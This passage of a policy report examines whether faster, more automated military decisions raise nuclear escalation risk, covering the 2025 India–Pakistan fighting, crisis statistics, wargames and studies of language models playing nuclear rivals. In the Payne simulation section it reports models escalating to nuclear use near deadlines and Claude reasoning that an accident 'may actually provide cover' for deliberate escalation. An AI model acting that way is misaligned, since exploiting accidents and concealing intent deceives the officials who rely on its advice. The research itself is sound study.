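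Slowing the batteries down was also risky. If the object diving at the crew on March 23 had been an anti-radar missile, waiting another minute would have killed them. The best remedies, such as repairing the link to headquarters or requiring more evidence before firing at anything that could be an aircraft, let the batteries respond to real missiles as fast as before.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

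The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan tests the argument in a conflict between two nuclear-armed states. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count it as their sixth militarised crisis since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls it the two countries' most severe confrontation since their 1971 war.

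| | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|
| April 22: gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir | |
| May 7, about 1 a.m.: India strikes sites that it links to militants | 15 days |
| May 7: Pakistani fighters engage Indian aircraft | Minutes |
| May 7–9: both sides use drones, missiles and artillery | Usually less than a day between rounds |
| May 10, before dawn: India strikes Pakistani air bases | Hours |
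| May 10, around dawn: Pakistan strikes Indian military sites | A few hours |
| May 10, 5 p.m. Indian time: ceasefire | About half a day |

Some of these times are approximate. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) warns that false information reached unprecedented levels and still obscures what happened.

Quick responses did not deter much in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India attacked even though it had good reason to expect a fast reply, since in 2019 Pakistan had answered an Indian air strike within about a day and shot down an Indian fighter. In 2025 Pakistan responded within minutes and, by its own count, brought down several Indian aircraft. India later admitted losses without giving a number, but it attacked again the next day. India's strikes on Pakistani air defences didn't stop Pakistan's drones either. There is little public sign that either government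 was about to order a ground invasion, which weakens the argument that fast replies kept both sides from something worse.

Both governments say their last attack ended the fighting. India says its strikes on air bases made Pakistan ask for a ceasefire. Dawn's *The 12 hours that changed everything* (2026) reports that a year later the Pakistani state was celebrating the conflict as a success against Indian aggression. The attacks came so close together, and so close to urgent diplomacy, that the timing fits either account.

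Automated systems played a part, perhaps a small one. Both sides sent many drones, and their air-defence networks combined radar data automatically. No public evidence shows that software ordered an attack. Saima Afzal, a security researcher, argues in Foreign Policy In Focus that in at least one phase, rapid detection led to faster alerts and left less time to verify what was happening. Afzal doesn't say which phase or which system, and accepts that commanders and politicians stayed in control.

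Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that when India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Nur Khan air base, Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in making India look reckless, but the figure is plausible. A BrahMos covers nearly a kilometre a second, so it flies at most 45 kilometres in that time, and ground radar may not detect a low-flying missile much farther away. Nobody can identify a warhead that quickly, so Pakistan in effect found out whether the missile was nuclear when it exploded. Waiting was safe only because one missile could not destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces.

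The fighting between India and Pakistan ended with telephone calls. The Stimson Center mainly credits American diplomacy, and *How India and Pakistan walked back from brink of all-out war* (Singh, 2025) describes quiet back-channel talks. India insists that the two armies' directors of military operations agreed directly to stop. Both accounts could be true if American pressure led to the directors' call. According to BASIC, such diplomacy depends on each side's confidence that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation.

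These calls took most of a day. In the last twelve hours, the two sides would have had time for about four rounds of strikes at one every three hours, or 24 at one every thirty minutes. Fast forces might therefore do much more damage before diplomats could stop them, even if no single response came too soon.

### Counting the cases

Statistics might help where single cases are so open to dispute. Frederick and colleagues examined 259 crises between states since the Second World War, using data from the International Crisis Behavior project. In 21 of them, the United States sent extra forces to support a threatened country before serious fighting began. On their list, seven of these 21 crises (a third) escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of the other 238. Their summary gives the first figure as little more than a quarter.

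None of the crises in which American presidents deployed ground troops escalated to major violence, but there were only four. About 36 percent of all 259 crises stayed below that level, so four picked at random would all have done so less than 2 percent of the time. But presidents didn't choose at random where to send troops. They may have avoided the most explosive crises, which would make the deployments look more effective than they were. Or they may have sent troops only where deterrence was hardest, which would make the record even more impressive.

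Some of the apparent successes look weaker when examined closely. Frederick and colleagues write that American troop movements don't seem to have mattered much to the Soviet decision not to escalate over Berlin in 1958 and 1959. In 1968, American forces gathered near North Korea after it captured the intelligence ship *Pueblo*, but they didn't get the ship back and probably deterred nothing that North Korea was planning. The Taiwan crisis of 1958 is a better example of deterrence. Mao Zedong was shelling two islands without a firm plan to take them, but according to a Chinese official's memoir he said, "we would land if circumstances allowed". American forces helped break the blockade of the islands and made a landing less attractive.

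The RAND study found no evidence that crisis deployments helped threatened countries get what they wanted. A Stimson Center analysis of more than 100 cases since the Cold War, described in Breaking Defense (2020), found that moving new forces into a region during a crisis made the adversary more likely to back down, while forces already there made no difference. The Stimson analysis covered American attempts to coerce other countries, whereas the RAND study covered support for countries under threat.

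The evidence on forces stationed abroad outside crises is also mixed. RAND found that heavy ground forces near a threatened ally were associated with fewer conflicts, whereas the evidence for ships and aircraft, which can move fastest, was weak or inconsistent. Light ground troops inside the ally's borders were associated with more low-level disputes, although that result depends heavily on the case of Japan. Frederick and colleagues suggest that light forces may arrive fast enough to provoke an opponent without being strong enough to stop it. If so, a government that sends weaker forces because they arrive sooner may deter its opponent less.

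### Why the data say little about speed

None of these figures measures how many hours a government took to respond. *The democratic patience* (Kenealy 2025) comes closer, with data on nearly 950 states in crisis. Among states that responded with violence, democracies were about 40 percent less likely to do so at any given moment. If that difference stayed constant, democracies would wait ten days on average where dictatorships waited six. But the comparison includes only states that eventually used force, so it leaves out any government that waited, learned that its fear was mistaken and never fired. Those cases are the ones people cite as the benefit of waiting.

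Other research suggests that delay may be dangerous. Chiba (2019) cites a finding that longer crises are more likely to turn violent. This could be because accidents and provocations have more time to happen. As with Schelling's black box, a small daily risk adds up even if nobody becomes more aggressive. Harder disputes probably also take longer to settle, which could explain some of the pattern.

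Studies also differ in how they measure time. *What is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) analysed 475 crises and found little support for the idea that threats either calm or inflame a crisis. Ultimatums tended to come before longer crises, and battles before shorter ones. But the study measured length by counting sentences in written histories, so a sentence about one minute counts as much as a sentence about a month.

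Combining events into daily totals can also distort estimates of who responds to whom. If one side fires a rocket in the morning, the other bombs it at noon and the first fires again that evening, a daily record shows only that both attacked. *Timing Is Everything* (Klinenberg 2025) used records from Israel and Gaza at five-minute intervals and found that each side usually responded within a day.

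A more basic problem is that urgent crises cause both fast responses and violence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 urgent crises and 100 calmer ones. Governments respond fast in 80 of the urgent crises and 20 of the calmer ones. Sixty percent of the urgent crises and 10 percent of the calmer ones turn violent, regardless of how fast governments respond. Then 50 of the 100 crises with fast responses turn violent, compared with 20 of the 100 with slow responses. Fast responses appear to cause violence, even though speed has no effect in this example.

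A fast response could even appear to make violence more likely when it actually makes it less likely. Suppose a fast response lowers the chance of violence in an urgent crisis from 70 percent to 50 percent, and everything else stays the same. Violence then accompanies 42 of the 100 fast responses and 22 of the slow ones. Researchers can correct for this if they know how urgent each crisis was, but much of that urgency depended on fears that leaders never wrote down.

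The crisis data also leave out attacks that rivals never attempted. The International Crisis Behavior project counts an event as a crisis only if leaders see a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. If a country's reputation for quick responses stops a rival from making trouble, the project has no crisis to record. Every case in the data also involves some time pressure, so researchers can't compare these crises with similar ones that lacked it.

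The best evidence in this literature may be about what governments do rather than how quickly they do it. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) examines the first three moves in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. When a militarily strong country opened a crisis without violence, its opponent was more likely to respond without violence too, perhaps because nobody mistook the restraint for weakness. The study confirmed only five of the 18 such predictions it tested, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It also notes that quick escalation can make a government's threats more believable and its promises less so. An opponent that believes the threat may still refuse to back down if it expects to be attacked anyway.

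## What experiments show about automation, deadlines and escalation

Each historical crisis happened only once, so nobody can find out what its leaders would have done with less time. Experiments avoid this problem by giving similar people, or the same computer program, two versions of an invented crisis that differ in one respect.

Four recent studies bear on the argument about speed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, surveyed the British public and members of Parliament about automated nuclear threats. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games with experienced national-security professionals. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked such models for advice in 151 short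 scenarios. None of the four varied how long anyone had to think. They varied other things, which are easy to confuse with speed:

| | Who made the choices | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Horowitz | About 1,860 members of the British public and 117 members of Parliament | Whether Putin or a computer would order a nuclear launch |
| CSIS | 29 professionals with at least ten years' experience | Whether players knew how much AI their rival had |
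| Payne | Three language models | The limit on the number of turns, along with the story |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight language models | The country asking for advice and the wording of the question |

### Does a computer make a nuclear threat more believable?

The survey is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon immediately if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some respondents read that Putin had given the order and would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch by itself as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. The threatened launch was immediate in both versions, so the survey tested the effect of who controlled the launch, not the effect of speed.

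The clearest result came from a September 2023 experiment with 800 people. Some read that Russia's threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's red line was automated, while others read that Putin would decide. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher. They were also less willing to cross it, with 20 percent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

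In the first survey, the automated version said that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that line when they repeated the survey with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. In an August 2026 article, they put the gain in believability at over 13 points, apparently using this larger survey.

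Members of Parliament reacted differently. In October 2024, 117 of them read both versions in random order. On average, they thought nuclear use was about as likely with Putin in control (38.5 percent) as with the computer in control (39.1 percent). Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale, their average answer moved by only 0.18 points.

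It seems odd that automation would make legislators more likely to back down when they found the threat no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that legislators may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and that nuclear war is so terrible that such doubt is a reason for caution. Legislators may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for yielding to something unprecedented. But the effect on legislators is small enough that it could partly be chance. The public's answers also hint that belief in the threat is only part of the reason people back down. In a 2025 draft, Schwartz and Horowitz calculated that it explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on the public's willingness to defy Putin.

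### The problem of accidents

Respondents also estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO respected the red line. In the first public survey, automation raised this estimate by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz think the higher perceived risk could help the side making the threat, because a frightened opponent may want to end the crisis quickly.

Automation could also weaken a threat. A threat works by making compliance safer than defiance, and automation made both look more dangerous to the public by about the same amount. On average, the legislators estimated that respecting the red line would cut the chance of nuclear use from 38.5 percent to 26.3 percent with Putin in control, and from 39.1 percent to 28.2 percent with the computer in control. Complying would therefore reduce the risk slightly less under automation, by about 11 points instead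 of 12. Schelling's black box would likewise put less pressure on an opponent if it might go off even after the opponent complied.

A leader can also make a threat more believable without automating it, by stating it explicitly. The 2025 draft compared both nuclear threats with a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat under Putin's control moved the legislators by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, about twice the effect of then handing the decision to a computer.

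Outside a survey, an opponent might also suspect that the automated system was a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they found "meaningful but modest". The survey therefore gives limited support to the idea that automation makes threats more credible, and only when an aggressor makes the threat.

### What 29 experienced players did

In the CSIS games, held in early 2023, two nuclear-armed countries, Green and Purple, confronted each other over Orange, Green's small ally. Green and Purple could both retaliate after a nuclear attack. Everyone played Green, and the organisers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capability, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

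Each player began by choosing three responses from a list of 24, which included diplomatic, economic and military measures. Purple then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's troops and four advisers from Green. In the last round, Purple used conventional weapons against Green's own early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. Such an attack gives a government good reason to fear for its ability to retaliate.

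On most measures, the two groups did not differ significantly. They used similar mixes of diplomacy and force, attacked similar parts of Purple's military network and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities had not changed the players' basic strategy. The exception came in the last round, when players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They argued that hitting hard would make up for what they didn't know and stop the fighting from escalating.

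Neither result deserves much weight. With 29 players, CSIS could detect only very large effects. If four of 15 players in one group and eight of 14 in the other chose a harsh response, the share would be more than twice as high in the second group, but the difference would not be statistically significant on a standard test. The significant result could be a false positive, because CSIS made at least six comparisons, and six independent tests have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference by luck.

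The players' discussions are more informative. Both groups wanted to slow the crisis down, mainly through direct talks with Purple's leaders. Some of those who knew about Purple's AI proposed attacking or deceiving the systems that supported its decisions, so that Purple couldn't retaliate at machine speed. That would be a risky way to gain time, as CSIS warns that blinding a rival could trigger an automated retaliation system like Perimeter. Players in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice.

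The players also considered whether Purple's warning software might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack. CSIS doubts it would, because wars are rare and a program trained on past events should classify the surveillance as something more ordinary. This is reasonable for software trained on years of real activity. It is less reassuring for nuclear warning software, because its designers have to rely on simulated attacks and can make them as common as they like in the training data.

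In another series of wargames, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested the vulnerability of nuclear forces more directly by giving some teams a way to hack into a rival's nuclear command system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, many teams used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the teams that had it launched a nuclear attack. This fits the view that the security of each side's forces matters most, although these games didn't test speed either.

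### Language models with a limited number of turns

Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, comes closest to testing time pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne had given each action a number, which the models didn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for nuclear attacks on cities. Returning to the positions held before the crisis scored 0, all-out conventional war 100 and a limited nuclear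 strike 450.

Nine games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The table leaves games against a copy of the same model out of the wins:

| | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
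| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Average actions show that only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines, although both its wins and Claude's changed. GPT-5.2's most extreme action in a typical game rose from 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to about 900. It reached 450 or higher in one of its six open-ended games and all eight of its deadline games, a difference that luck would rarely produce. Claude did worse mainly because GPT-5.2 had changed. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

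### Why a turn limit is different from a stopwatch

Payne's deadline reduced the number of decisions left, not the time available for each one, so the models could reason as fully on the last turn as on the first. His results therefore provide little evidence about how a president would act with seven minutes to assess a missile warning. They are more relevant to an ultimatum, such as Robert Kennedy's request on October 27, 1962, for a Soviet commitment by the next day.

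Even for ultimatums, the game is artificial because it ends at the deadline. In one contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, the last turn, and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won, and Claude had no further turn in which to retaliate. A real government that used a nuclear weapon just before a deadline would still have to face the consequences. Half of the deadline games ended on the last turn or within two turns of it, so the lack of later turns may explain much of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

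The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, which were about alliances and the rise of a new power. One deadline scenario described an enemy nuclear attack as imminent and stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Another stated that defeat would destroy the model's government and that "all options must be considered". Those statements might lead a model to choose nuclear weapons even without a deadline.

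Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The mineral contest is better evidence for a deadline effect because its briefing didn't mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still used them. He writes that in earlier rounds, where nothing enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that its survival required striking first. Those rounds are the closest thing to a fair comparison, but he doesn't say how many such games there were.

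### A game that rewarded escalation

The side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so the models' escalation isn't surprising. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made it hard for models to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

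A simpler explanation is the rules, under which one side's gain was always the other's loss. The models therefore had nothing like the American missiles in Turkey to trade. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions under a deadline, and each got something in return.

The open-ended games give some support to the view that a weak response invites attack. GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. But threats weren't a reliable remedy, because the opponent backed off on the turn after a nuclear threat or strike only about a quarter of the time. Two copies of Claude treated each other's threats as highly credible, crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also treated each other's statements as credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.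 These are single games, but they suggest that a believable threat deters only an opponent that is willing to stop.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one. The program disclosed the accident only to the model that had made the move. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice raised its already extreme actions to that level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, in the scenario where it was told that striking first would mean survival.

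Schelling had proposed that a government should tell its rival about an accident at once. The models could have done this in their public statements, but some produced plans to use the accident instead. Claude's reasoning included the claim that the accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate escalation. Whatever the cause, this tendency is a problem in software that might help draft messages during a crisis.

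### What "95 percent" means

Payne's simulation became famous for the claim that language models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", as Singer puts it in a commentary in AI Frontiers. Singer also says a New York Post headline was accurate in describing the models as more willing than people to start a nuclear war. But Payne ran no games with human players, so his study can't support that comparison.

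The 95 percent is the share of games, 20 of 21, in which at least one side reached 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of the actions above 450 are threats: demanding surrender while targeting cities, and preparing a last-chance strike. In three cases, a model made such a threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with nuclear use may therefore be somewhat lower than 95 percent.

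The share of decisions at 450 or higher is far smaller, between 4 and 11 percent. Payne counts 28 such actions that had a turn after them, out of roughly 650 actions in the tournament. If every action from the last turn of each game were also at this level, the total would be at most 70.

Small rates add up over a game. The average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of all games would include one.

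At the same 2 percent risk per decision, a crisis with five decisions would carry about a 10 percent risk, and one with thirty about 45 percent. If faster planning lets two governments make thirty moves in the time they once needed for five, the danger could rise even if each decision is no riskier than before. The calculation fails if most of the extra moves are harmless or if both sides become more careful as the crisis goes on.

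### Asking the same question five times

All three companies have released newer models since Payne's tournament. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark from August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 again, along with later versions of Claude and Gemini and five other models. Its 151 scenarios covered crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and 76 of them concerned escalation. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of three options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all topics.

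The share of escalation answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) to 23 percent (GLM, another Chinese model). Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Gemini chose no escalation 58 percent of the time. The models appear much less aggressive here than in Payne's tournament, partly because these figures count answers instead of whole games. The format also matters, because a model answering a single question isn't trying to recover from a losing position and isn't rewarded for being more aggressive than an opponent.

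The benchmark also helps show how much Payne's dramatic stories might have influenced the models. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear answers by only 4.2 points, and the largest increase was 8.3 points, for DeepSeek. Alarming words alone therefore don't seem enough to explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much in the tournament. A losing position with no turns left probably mattered more, although a multiple-choice question and a long game are hard to compare.

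The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of the difference may reflect what those governments have said about their own weapons. But an analyst who used such a model to predict what North Korea would do could overestimate the risk of attack.

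The most troubling result is that the models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 percent of escalation questions. On 24 percent, they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't necessarily indicate caution.

An official who asks a model only once can't see this instability. If the model recommends a nuclear option in one out of five answers to a question, asking five times will produce conflicting answers about two-thirds of the time. Staff in a hurried headquarters may ask once and act on the answer. A computer can repeat the question in seconds, which makes this an easy check, provided somebody has decided in advance to require it and people have time to deal with conflicting advice.

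The benchmark has no human answers, so it can't show whether experts would be calmer or more consistent than the models. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Jensen and colleagues summarise, compared models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers.

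### How to test speed itself

Researchers could test the effects of deadlines and automation directly by showing participants the same false alarm and giving some two minutes to judge it and others ten. Half of each group would also see output from a program that mistakenly classified the attack as real. The researchers could then measure whether extra time helps people reject a false alarm, and whether it still helps when a program has misclassified it.

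Such an experiment would need many more players than the CSIS games. If having ten minutes instead of two cut the share of people who recommend a launch from 20 percent to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 people with each time limit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding 400 experienced officers would be difficult, and none of them would feel the fear that comes with a real warning.

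Language models would be much easier to test. Jensen and colleagues gave every model up to 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, for its reasoning and answer together. Repeating the same questions with a limit of 500 would show whether models choose nuclear options more often when they have less room to reason. But this would test only the software, and a person reading its advice might react differently to a deadline.

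## Can a state afford to decide more slowly than its rival?

Suppose an experiment showed that officers with ten minutes to decide reject false alarms far more often than officers with two. A government could believe the result and still plan around two minutes, because it fears that its rival will fire while it is still deciding. Its rival may reason the same way, so both can end up with short deadlines even though both would prefer more time.

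### The fear of being slower

Imagine that countries A and B each choose a posture. A slow posture leaves time to check a warning before responding, while a fast one relies on launch on warning or automated responses. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's comes first in each pair:

| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is slow | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

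Two slow countries do best, with 10 each, because neither is likely to start a war by mistake. Two fast countries get 4 each because either might start one. If only one country is fast, the slow one gets 0 because it could lose its weapons before it decides anything. The fast one gets 8 instead of 10 because it may still act on a false alarm.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a deer together but any of them may run off after a hare. If A thinks B will stay slow with probability *p*, being slow is better when

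*10p > 8p + 4(1 − p), or p > 2/3*

A government that is only 60 percent sure its rival will decide slowly therefore chooses speed. The rival sees this and speeds up too, so each gets a payoff of 4 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had stayed slow.

Survivable forces raise A's payoff for being the slower side above 0. Suppose A keeps so many warheads on submarines at sea that B can't disarm it. B might still start a war by mistake, but A no longer loses everything by waiting. If being the slower side is now worth 6, A does better by being slow whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B is slow, and 6 instead of 4 if B is fast. This is the arithmetic behind Horowitz's view that states confident in their second-strike capability can automate cautiously. If being the slower side is worth only 3, A still does better by being slow as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-three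 chance that B will be slow too.

People who distrust restraint would instead change the payoff for being the only fast country, which might be 12 rather than 8 if that country could win a war or dictate terms. With vulnerable forces, each side would then choose speed even if it were certain that the other would stay slow, so reassurance would not help.

Some nuclear states have chosen to be slow. Britain announced in 1998 that the missiles on its patrolling submarine would normally need several days' notice to fire, and no rival seems to have exploited the delay. But Britain's ally, the United States, can launch missiles in minutes, and some of Britain's safety may depend on that.

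China has no such ally, yet for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. It apparently trusted that a few would survive an attack and would be enough. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces now describe a move towards launch on warning, as China builds missile silos and early-warning satellites. Fear of accurate American weapons and missile defences probably explains part of the change.

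### Ending launch on warning

A president could give up launch on warning without building or dismantling anything. Officers would still track an incoming attack, protect the leadership and prepare to retaliate, but nobody would ask the president to decide within six minutes.

In a real attack, the United States could lose most of its 400 land-based missiles. But if eight submarines were at sea, each with 20 missiles and four warheads per missile, 640 warheads would remain.

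As critics point out, silos make a better target when the attacker knows the missiles will still be in them. But attacking them would still be inefficient. If each silo missile carries one warhead and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, it uses 800 warheads to destroy 400 and still has to face the defender's submarines.

Critics also object that Moscow couldn't tell whether the policy had really changed. This matters less than it seems, because the change would make the president less likely to act on a false alarm even if Moscow didn't believe the policy had changed.

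American policy has moved only slightly in this direction. In 2013, President Obama told the Pentagon to plan less around launching under attack but to keep the ability to do so. Congress has repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of land-based missiles.

### The race back to alert

A president could reverse such an order in minutes, so some former officers and scientists want physical delays, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles due for retirement. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps about a week later.

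The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected taking more weapons off alert, arguing that an enemy might attack before the United States had finished putting them back on alert.

Suppose each side needs 24 hours to restore all its missiles and works at a steady rate. If A starts six hours before B, then twelve hours after A starts, A has half its missiles ready and B has a quarter. B's leaders may think A is preparing to attack, and A's leaders know their lead will be gone by the thirtieth hour. Schelling saw the same problem in the mobilisations of 1914.

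Supporters answer that a head start gains little if both sides keep submarines ready at sea. The two sides could also make restoration take weeks. That would leave time for talks but would also prolong the period in which one side is ahead.

A government can end launch on warning by order alone. Its missiles then stay ready, so no race to rearm them can start, but outsiders can't check that it has kept its word. If it also puts its warheads in storage, inspectors can check that, but both sides could then race to put warheads back on missiles. For a country with secure submarines, the order alone looks like the better choice, because most of the benefit doesn't depend on the rival's trust.

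### Forces that can wait

Governments can also gain time to decide by building weapons that are harder to destroy. The United States expects to pay well over $100 billion for twelve new missile submarines, more than Pakistan or North Korea could afford. Mobile launchers are much cheaper, but AI may make them easier to find.

Making one country safer can also leave its rival less time to decide. A submarine near an enemy's coast can wait to fire, but it can also strike in 15 minutes. If it patrolled farther away, it could still retaliate, and the rival would have more warning. But an agreement to do this would be hard to check, because the navies would have to reveal where their submarines were.

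A country with missile defences can worry less about a single missile and may therefore be more willing to wait. But its defences can also give a rival more reason to launch early. If the rival expects 20 of its missiles to survive an attack and the defences to stop half of those, it has only ten to retaliate with, and more reason to launch all its missiles before they come under attack. In January 2025, President Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, later called the Golden Dome. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites this as an example of nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

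### Limits inside the software

Armed forces can build pauses into their own automated systems. In the earlier example of rival naval drones, the first navy could program its drones to do nothing more than move away when jammed until a person approved a stronger response. The escalation would stop there, and the other navy wouldn't have to change anything.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required such a weapon to finish its attack within a set time and area. If it could not, it had to stop or get further instructions from its operator.

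An enemy that learns the limits can exploit them. If a ship's software pauses for approval after two shots, an attacker will send three missiles. Designers can exempt shots at incoming missiles and apply the limit only to attacks on ships, aircraft and launch sites. But the exemption depends on the software correctly identifying what is incoming, and the Tornado shootdown of 2003 showed that software can get this wrong.

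Critics also say that whoever pauses first will lose, because a navy can halt only its own side, unlike a stock exchange, which can halt trading for everyone. How much this matters depends on where the fighting is. A patrol might lose a few drones during a one-minute pause. For a crew with 100 seconds before a missile hits, the same pause would use more than half the time available, and secure nuclear submarines elsewhere would not help them.

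### Rules for encounters between machines

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to stay clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

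The agreement covered behaviour that a sailor could see from the deck. Neither navy had to give up a ship or explain how its weapons worked, which is why people who study military AI see it as an attractive model. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security.

Such an agreement might require drones to identify themselves as uncrewed, keep a fixed distance from foreign ships, and turn away on receiving a standard signal. If one malfunctioned, its owner would know which officer to call. The rules would have to be more exact than those of 1972, because a programmer has to enter a specific distance and can't rely on a captain to judge what counts as too close.

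These rules would let a rival predict how the drones will behave. A navy that wanted the drones out of an area could keep signalling them to turn away. The rules also wouldn't stop a deliberate provocation. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

Critics add that navies in 1972 had sailors to protect, and may care less about losing a drone. This could make provocation more common but also easier to forgive. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

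The United States and China have agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, announced after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Like the 1963 hotline, it could help a government explain an accident, but it doesn't set rules that would prevent one. It also depends on somebody answering, and China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

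### What governments have promised

Governments have found it easier to promise who will decide than how long the decision will take. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

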